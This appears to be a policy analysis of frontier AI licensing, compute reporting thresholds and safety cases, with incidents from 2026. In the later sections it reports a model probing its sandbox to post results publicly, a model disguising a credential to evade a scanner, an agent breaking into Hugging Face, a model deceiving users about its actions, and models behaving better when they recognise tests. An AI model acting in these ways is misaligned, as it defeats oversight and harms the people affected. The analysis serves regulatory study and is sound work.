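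Advocates of binding rules also point out that if the government doesn't decide, the companies will. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and others in a letter to the Senate. They argued that companies had broken the public's trust and had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They asked for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. This is a strong argument against voluntary schemes, but it doesn't show that licences are necessary, because a law like the EU's can make standards and audits binding without them.

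Cost is harder to judge. The most specific figure comes from the CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, which estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also concerns differences between state laws, so it is almost no help in judging the cost of licensing.

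If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, Run A's 10,000 chips cost $720,000 a day. Leaving them idle during a 30-day wait for a training licence would cost the company about $22 million, roughly a tenth of its yearly research budget. It could avoid much of this cost by applying early or using the chips for other work. For a company that spends billions, the fee matters less than falling a month behind a competitor, which is a reason to apply the same waiting period in every country.

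### American bills and talks with China in late 2026

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would cover only developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP. It would require independent audits and incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Commerce could issue this order itself, whereas Anthropic's draft would send it to a judge.

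The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is rewriting the bill. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte, a Republican, has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senators from both parties have been negotiating a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put that deal on hold.

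The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and whose operators earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

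The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would go much further and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal safety agency. Because the Republican president opposes slowing AI down, a law that regulates a few large developers seems more likely to pass than a pause or a licensing system, though even that law might not pass.

The talks between the United States and China have not produced common thresholds, audits or licences. Congress may make an agreement harder to reach. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want to attach chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A permanent ban would rule out Belfield's proposed agreement, which would offer China access to chips in return for accepting safety rules.

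### Run A escapes most of the American rules

| Rule | Run A (3 × 10^25 FLOP, $50 million revenue, $200 million research budget) | Run B (10^23 FLOP, university group) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | No duties | No duties |
| Hassabis's standards body | Probably a review before release, voluntary at first | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
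| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Both levels of duties | On the edge of the first level |

Run A uses three times the compute threshold in Anthropic's criteria, but its developer has only a tenth of the threshold revenue and a fifth of the threshold research budget. The developer could therefore release an autonomous, expert-level model without publishing a risk report or hiring an evaluator. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing for Run A costs about $50 million, so a company could do several such runs a year and still spend far less than $1 billion. Anthropic's financial thresholds make the exemption much wider than the compute threshold alone would.

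In the EU, the same company would have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and protect it against theft. Hassabis's benchmarks would probably cover the model too, since they depend on what it can do. So among the rules that don't require a licence, only those that ignore the company's size apply to Run A.

Run B uses 10^23 FLOP, which is exactly the threshold above which the Commission's guidelines apply. If the group used slightly more compute, it would normally have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Releasing the model under a free and open-source licence would remove most of the documentation duties, and the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The university would have no duties under any of the American proposals.

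## Who must report computing power, and can the reports be trusted?

The EU would require Run A's developer to notify the Commission. Reporting is usually the first duty above a scheme's exempt tier, and the heavier duties depend on it, because an authority can't demand a safety case from a developer it doesn't know about. Aguirre and Belfield also want a separate report from whoever operates the chips, so that officials can compare it with the developer's.

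### What a developer reports, and when

Aguirre would have developers enter every run above 10^25 FLOP in a government database, but he doesn't list what the entry should contain. MIRI's draft asks for the training code and data. The most detailed list comes from a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. They recommend that a developer report:

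- the number and type of chips for each phase of training
- the share of full speed it expects the chips to reach, and the number format
- its estimate of the total compute, with the method and assumptions
- the shortest and longest time the run might take
- a timetable with milestones and a completion date

Officials could use these figures to redo the developer's calculation, then check the result against an estimate based on the model's size and training data instead of the hardware. For most language models, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applies this method to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

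Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring both estimates and taking their geometric mean. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore report 8 × 10^24 and still be within the margin.

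Under the EU's AI Act, the notice is due within two weeks of the developer learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. It is not obvious when a developer learns this. Data centre planning may start up to a year before training, when any estimate is very uncertain. Small test runs two to six weeks before training make the estimate more reliable. Erben and colleagues prefer the point when the company commits its chips, a few days to two weeks before training (their summary says three to four weeks), because the company has not yet spent most of the money. They would also ask for further reports after training and when the model is final.

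Two weeks is enough time to register a training run, but probably not for the code review by foreign inspectors that MIRI's draft requires. Some developers may move to continuous training, which has no clear start. In that case, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give notice when they commit to a training programme that they expect to pass the threshold within a set period.

### Which operations count

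Aguirre's counting rule, in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, is the broadest. It traces back from any output of the finished model and counts every computation that could have changed that output. This includes preparing the data, the main training run, and fine-tuning (a shorter round of training that adapts the model). It also includes the training of any larger model that supplied training data. If that model learned from another, the tracing continues until it reaches a point where a person significantly changed the material. The rule excludes computation spent on trial models that people looked at and discarded.

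Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold for Aguirre's register and the EU's upper level. Fine-tuning takes another 8 × 10^23. The company also used 1.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, which is text written by another model, in this case one with 500 billion parameters. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the synthetic data took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.03 × 10^25, and the company has to register. If it left either the fine-tuning or the synthetic data out of its count, the total would be below the threshold.

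Aguirre would then add the compute used to train the larger model, say 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Other rules leave out more. Heim and Koessler, for example, would count only the main training run.

| Computation | FLOP | Keep the Future Human | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Heim and Koessler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 8 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
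| Writing the synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes, unless the data is public | No, if other models could use it | No |
| Training the larger model | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Total | | 3.03 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |

The same model therefore exceeds the threshold under only two of the four rules. An international register would need to settle which rule to use for its figures to be meaningful.

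Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that fine-tuning used too little compute to matter, usually around 1 per cent of the main run and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. Outside companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and each round would require a new measurement. The argument has since weakened. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's developer used about 20 per cent of the model's training compute after the main run. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after the main run can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20.

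Erben and colleagues count a computation if it changes the final model's parameters, or if it produces material that depends on the model's current state. They illustrate the second condition with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from that move took about 10^11, so a rule that counted only the learning would leave out more than 99 per cent of the operations.

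They treat ordinary synthetic text differently, because a company can store it, sell it or train other models on it. They also don't want a company that generates its own synthetic data to have a higher computing total than one that buys the same data. However, they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data as counting toward the total.

The Commission counts the computing power used to generate synthetic data if the data is private, including samples the developer discarded. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects that much synthetic data never reaches the final training set. This matters near the threshold. If the company in the example had kept a tenth of its synthetic text and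 counted only that, its total would be 8.95 × 10^24 and it would not have to register.

The rules also differ on how to count compute for models built from other models. If a developer joins ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, the Commission's guidelines appear to give a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, though they admit that a developer could hide compute this way.

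Aguirre's rule is the hardest to evade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a loophole in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Aguirre's rule closes this loophole by counting the teacher's compute toward the smaller model's total.

But it would also cover many people who are not evading anything. If the university group in Run B used some text from a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, its total would rise from 10^23 to just over 2 × 10^25, and it would have to register. The group might not be able to find out the larger model's total. Chatbot-written text is common on the web, so many new models could have other models' compute added to their totals. The Commission avoids this by excluding public synthetic data. At its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, it counts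 only computation that directly updates the model's parameters, so private synthetic data would not put Run B over the threshold either.

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's draft would ban any modification above 10^23 FLOP.

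Aguirre proposes capping running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s, and his appendix also explains how to measure it. For a model in steady use, he counts roughly the full speed of the cluster that runs it. A popular chatbot on a single cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore reach the cap, even if each answer took little computation. It is less clear how the cap would apply if the company spread copies of the chatbot over several clusters.

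### Checking who rents the chips

A developer that wants to hide a training run won't register it. If it rents its chips, however, the compute provider knows that somebody is using them, and a know-your-customer check requires the provider to find out who. Microsoft and several researchers had already proposed such checks for AI when Egan and Heim (2023) worked out a version for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

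The scheme uses records that providers already keep. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations (FLOP). An H100 chip at half speed performs 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. The provider adds up each customer's use and sets warnings that trigger as the total approaches the government's threshold. Customers above the threshold must show who they are and who ultimately owns them. The provider keeps records, reports customers that match the government's "high-risk" profiles, and can cut off their access. It doesn't need to see customers' code or data.

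Egan and Heim see checks on customers who rent chips as more precise than export controls. A government can't recall a chip once a company has exported it, but a provider can switch off a rented one at any time. The check should also confirm that the customer is a real legal entity, partly to prevent an AI system from renting chips for itself and making copies of itself.

The international versions are stricter. ControlAI's compute licence would require customer checks at every site above 10^17 FLOP/s. The Pause Button proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would require providers to log all use under verified identities and refuse large amounts of compute to unverified users. It would later add reports from the chips themselves.

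### What governments have required

When Egan and Heim wrote in October 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that same month. According to Heim and Koessler, the order required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of their safety tests. Companies also had to report the existence and location of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

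Ansari writes that the order required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. But *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Fist and colleagues, still described the identification rules as "proposed" in March 2024. The duty probably depended on detailed rules that officials had not yet finished.

The government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order at least showed governments can run a reporting system based on compute. But it lasted only about 15 months, and Ansari acknowledges that nobody tested whether the reports would stay accurate if a developer had reason to lie.

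The EU's duty to notify is in force, and the Commission can enforce it by demanding information, testing models itself, and fining a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Run A's developer earns $50 million a year, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, roughly a third of its revenue. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

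The Commission has less power over compute providers. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act lets officials demand data from cloud companies or impose customer checks on them. They also note that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help. The American export rule of November 2026 gives data centres a reason to ask where their customers are headquartered, but it is meant to keep computing power from certain countries and does not set up a register of training runs.

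### How much can officials learn by comparing the reports?

Developers can report their computing use with little extra work, since any company that spends tens of millions of dollars on computing already tracks it closely. Only the developer knows which operations went into which model. But a developer just above a threshold can avoid duties by reporting a lower number. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical way to check them.

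Providers have less reason to lie about a customer, and Ansari rates their billing records as usable today. The records show how long the chips ran, but only roughly how much work they did. Run A's provider would record about 16.7 million chip-hours, which would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed. Language-model training typically reaches between 20 and 60 per cent of full speed, according to Erben and colleagues, so the true total could be between 1.2 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If Run A's developer claimed to have used less than 10^25 FLOP, it would have to explain why its chips ran at less than 17 per cent of full speed.

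A smaller lie would be much harder to catch. A company that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP with its chips running at half of full speed would receive a bill for 8.3 million chip-hours. It could report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP by claiming that the chips ran at 33 per cent of full speed, which is quite normal. Officials could ask for the model's size and the amount of training data, but those figures would also come from the company.

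Provider reports are also weakest for some of the largest developers, because those developers own their chips. Erben and colleagues mention Meta, which announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s, and xAI, whose Memphis cluster had 100,000 by July 2024. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies could keep the same records on their own use. Officials would then get both reports from the same company, so the second would no longer be independent.

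A developer that rents computing power can split a training run between providers. If each provider checked only customers above 10^25 FLOP, Run A could use four cloud companies, and each would see about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could be hidden by splitting its 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. MIRI's draft starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP.

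The providers could prevent this by pooling their customers' totals. Egan and Heim want them to cooperate, and ask the American government to explain how they can share information without breaking competition law. A lower threshold for customer checks would also help. At 10^24 FLOP, Run A would need more than 30 providers instead of four. Each would supply only about 300 H100s, but the developer would have to coordinate the training of one model across all their sites.

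Splitting a training run across sites used to be technically very difficult because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but it is getting easier. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one case the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. This is above MIRI's monitoring threshold but less than 1 per cent of 10^25 FLOP, so these runs don't yet show that anyone could train a frontier model this way.

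Providers could also use software to recognise training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. In tests on ten types of model, such software was right 95 per cent of the time, which still means 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs. Researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

Other evidence can come from outside the two reports. Officials could look for models that perform much better than their reported compute would suggest, although a developer may simply have found a better algorithm. Employees could report violations, and the EU's Act already gives them whistleblower protection. (Finding a data centre that nobody has declared is a separate job for inspectors.)

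Regulators need staff to do all of this. Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, partly so that regulators could examine each model properly. The higher threshold would also free Run A's developer from the automatic duty to notify.

### Meters inside the chips

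A meter in each chip could count operations no matter who owned the chip or how many providers shared the run. Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 hardware mechanisms classifies such meters as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory use and power. Engineers designed them to help find faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software could tamper with them. Ansari thinks the counters could help a national regulator whose cloud companies cooperate, but considers them the weakest option against an adversary.

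One proposed design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each works on a renewable allowance of computation, like the clusters in Aguirre's scheme. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for defences against attacks such as working out their secret keys from tiny changes in power use.

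Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it monitors all instructions and data going in and out. This design is easier to protect, and Ansari prefers it for international agreements. But if an attacker defeats that one processor, the whole meter fails. Nobody has published measurements of how much the design would slow the chip down.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. If work had started when the survey appeared, meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Aguirre wants registration within about a year, so his scheme would have to rely on reports from developers and chip owners for several years.

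A meter could also miss some of the operations that count under Aguirre's rule. A model's total may include the operations used to train its teacher model, which another company may have trained years earlier on chips without meters. The sealed processor could in principle record a digital fingerprint of the training data. This would prove what data the developer used but not which model generated it, so officials would still have to get that information from the developer.

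## What must a developer show before training and before release?

An authority can learn the size of a training run from a compute report, but not whether the finished model will be dangerous, so many schemes require a safety case above a certain level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to both the development and deployment of an AI system, and counts design, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development.

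### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim about a particular use of a system, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the company behind Run A wants to sell access to its model through a website, and the regulator is worried about biological weapons. The company claims that this access will not give an amateur meaningful help in making one. The model performs at expert level, so the company can't argue that it lacks the necessary knowledge. Instead, the company argues that a filter blocks dangerous requests and that nobody can use the model without the filter. To support the first point, it reports that 20 biologists spent a month trying to get past the filter and failed. To support the second, it submits an outside audit of how it protects the model's weights.

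Both steps have to hold, because if a thief copies the weights, the filter no longer matters, however well it did in the trial. The regulator can also question the evidence for each step. For example, twenty biologists testing the filter for a month may miss ways around it that thousands of users would find over several years. The case covers only the website, so the company would need a new case if it decided to publish the weights.

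Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list four arguments that a safety case can use. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The argument from inability gets weaker as models improve, and developers can't yet rely much on trustworthiness. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot fully rely on its models' alignment during research, so it depends heavily on security and sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside. AI advisers would have to be trustworthy too. For the most capable models, that leaves mainly the argument from controls, which is the one Run A's company relies on.

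Before training, there is no model for the biologists to attack, so the safety case is mostly about precautions. The developer can offer results from earlier or smaller models, a forecast of the new model's abilities, a description of the sandbox, and a promise to stop if certain warning signs appear.

### Plans, risk bounds and formal proofs

The graduated schemes require stronger evidence at higher levels. ControlAI's training licence requires a plan for reducing risks, Aguirre's upper tiers require a bound on the risk of major harm, and the Future of Life Institute's top level requires a formal proof.

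| Proof | What the developer must show | Can anyone supply it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-mitigation plan | Which risks it expects and what it will do about them | Yes, and large developers publish such plans |
| Bounded risk | That the chance of major harm is below a level the authority has set | Not reliably |
| Formal proof | That the model's compliance with its specifications follows mathematically | No, for a frontier model |

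Companies have been writing plans for years. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compares several. The policies schedule tests during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting if the safeguards are insufficient. A plan is easy to demand because it doesn't have to prove anything about the model, but a developer can follow its plan and still release something dangerous. Plans can also leave gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but it covers internally used models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight.

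A risk bound is much harder. Suppose the authority will accept at most one successful attempt in 100,000 at getting past Run A's filter. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than p, the company needs about

n = 3 / p

attempts without a single success, which here means 300,000. Real attackers also copy whatever works, so their attempts are not independent. And the filter's failure rate is only part of the risk. The company would also have to estimate how many people will try, and how many of those who get instructions could carry them out. If each of the three numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

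Experts doubt that anyone can make such estimates well. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report asking 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking scored 1.23. OpenAI's position two years later suggests that the problem remains. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

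A formal proof would be harder still, because it requires a precise specification of what is to be proved. A mathematician can define what it means to sort a list correctly and then prove that a program always does so. Nobody has a comparable definition of "aligned with human values", and a frontier model consists of billions of learned numbers that no programmer wrote. Engineers might be able to prove something about the software around a model, such as that it never opens a network connection. That would support one step of a safety case, but the institute's top level requires a proof about the model itself.

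### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Somebody also has to choose the number for a risk bound. In the survey, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford asked who that should be. The experts firmly rejected leaving the choice to AI companies alone (−1.43) and also opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). Nearly all the proposals give the choice to a regulator or an international body, so they would have to add consultation to match this preference.

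The experts gave about equal support to three ways of setting the number: expert opinion (0.63), comparison with other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about copying the risks that people already accept in daily life, such as driving (−0.02). None of these methods had strong support, and the experts also tended to agree that thresholds from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82).

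They did favour two limits for each type of harm. Above the higher limit (1.25), a risk is unacceptable. Below the lower one (0.91), the developer needs no further safeguards. Between the two, the developer must keep adding safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle comes from industrial safety. Aguirre's tiers have a single authorised level, so a developer just below it would have no reason to reduce the risk further.

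When a risk estimate is too high, the experts wanted the company to scrutinise the system further before release (1.49), but they were evenly split over a strict rule against releasing it at all (0.00), mainly because the estimates are unreliable. This is the most awkward result for the graduated schemes, because a licence depends on a strict rule. The regulator could soften the rule by treating a high estimate as a reason for more tests, but this would make its decisions less predictable.

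Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, mostly from an OECD network of AI experts, but only 116 completed the questionnaire. About 61 per cent of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France, so the survey is weak evidence of what governments elsewhere would accept.

### What testers measure and what access they need

Evidence for a release decision comes largely from tests of the finished model. Some tests measure ability; for example, researchers can ask amateurs to plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model and compare the results. Other tests measure how the model behaves when nobody enforces the rules.

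OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, in September 2026, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In OpenAI's tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. Testing before release can therefore stop a model, even without a law. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. It would be harder for the company to hold back a dangerous model that users liked.

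Outside testers need more than a customer's access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Depending on the assessment, they can see saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the engineers. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings. Apollo Research will examine four claims, which together resemble a small safety case:

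- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- The model has not attempted subversion while employees were using it.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

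Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. That is much longer than the 30-day review in Hassabis's plan and nearly twice as long as Run A takes to train. It is also longer than the gap between some models, as OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. An authority that wanted this kind of assessment for every model would have to slow releases or keep its testers at the company permanently, so they could carry their knowledge from one model to the next.

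Testers who work for a foreign government also have to know that they have the right model, because a developer could show them a harmless version and release another. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. It can also confirm that the weights under test match the ones in use. But they warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded government, and a secure test is still useless if it measures the wrong thing.

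### Models that recognise a test

Even the right test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Researchers can check for this by giving a model two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one disguised as ordinary work, and comparing how often it breaks the rules in each.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2 per cent of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will see a rate of 1 per cent. If it recognises 95 per cent, they will see 0.1 per cent and conclude that the model is 20 times safer than it is. Testers would also need more attempts to establish a risk bound, because only unrecognised tests count as evidence. At 95 per cent recognition, the 300,000 attempts from the earlier example would become six million.

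OpenAI's September guidelines call on developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set specific thresholds for blocking a training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines show that OpenAI is concerned about models behaving differently in tests, but not how often they do. They would also stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning during training. If graders penalised suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to leave them out, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

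Developers can also make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked unsupervised for long periods and misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything it missed to be of low severity. This is modest evidence, because the reconstructions were imperfect and the model does not act identically each time. It is also little guide to failures that have not happened yet.

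### Who has to approve?

For now, the decision to train or release a model rests mostly with its developer. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, names the internal bodies that decide, such as Google DeepMind's safety councils and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

In mid-2026, however, the American government came close to deciding by itself. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staffer, argues that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become an involuntary licensing system. It cites the June restrictions on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's apparent decision to limit a new model to a few American companies at the government's request. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show. It argues that officials will always refuse if they have no standard for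 "safe enough". This is one critic's reading of a short period, but it makes a good case for writing the standard before creating the power to refuse.

Approval by one national authority is the quickest arrangement, but it leaves the decision to the country that gains most from the model. Aguirre's rule, which requires approval in every country where the model is used, protects the people exposed to it. A refusal closes only one market if the developer sells access online, but it in effect blocks the release everywhere if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can copy them across a border. If 30 authorities decide independently and each has a 95 per cent chance of approving, the chance that all approve is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. An international body would make one decision for everyone, but it would need access to rival countries' most valuable models.

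In September, OpenAI proposed common international technical standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and judging safeguards. Each government could adopt or ignore them and would make its own decisions. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's hope for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend the standards to be a system of licensing, mandatory pre-release testing or model approval. A licensing scheme could still use them. If thirty authorities agreed on what counts as evidence, they could share one set of tests, which would save time even if each voted separately.

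### Does a check at release come too late?

Several of the 2026 incidents involved models that were not on sale. In the case OpenAI described in July, employees had limited access to its long-running model. During one test, the company told the model to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the model instead followed the test's own instructions to publish them on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly. On another occasion, it disguised an access credential to get past a security scanner so that it could recover other systems' private solutions. Earlier models had usually stopped at such obstacles.

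The break-in at Hugging Face, which also began in a test, did more harm. Afterwards, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked such incidents to the growing risks of developing and testing capable models internally. A licence to sell could not have prevented these incidents, because nobody was selling the models.

The survey's respondents rated six points for checking whether a system exceeds a threshold, and they gave early checks the least support.

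| Time of the check | Mean agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.46 |
| During training | 0.83 |
| Before deployment | 1.46 |
| When a new version comes out | 1.30 |
| At regular intervals | 1.41 |
| After deployment | 1.04 |

The experts answered almost two years before the incidents and might answer differently now. But they had a good reason for their order, because an evaluator can learn more from a finished model than from a plan.

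A regulator reviewing OpenAI's plans before training could not have known that the model would be so persistent, but it could have asked whether the model would be able to reach the internet. OpenAI now thinks frontier training should take place with no live internet access. That rule is simple to check in advance, which is probably the best argument for some kind of approval before training. Approval would not be enough alone, because OpenAI already had a sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, and a regulator might well have approved it.

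That points to checks during training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI expanded its monitoring so that likely violations of critical security boundaries reach its safety staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used for the activity it covers. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. A national authority could demand the same, but it could hardly respond within 30 minutes unless it had staff or automatic controls on site.

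OpenAI draws a different lesson from its long-running model. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should release models gradually, watch them closely and be ready to withdraw them. Limited internal use did reveal the model's failures before customers encountered them. However, OpenAI has an interest in a conclusion that lets it keep deploying models, and the method works only while mistakes are small enough to correct. The argument still counts against schemes that rely on a single approval, whether before training or before release. In particular, a scheme that begins at public release would not cover the period when only the company's employees are using the model.

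### OpenAI's September position on training runs

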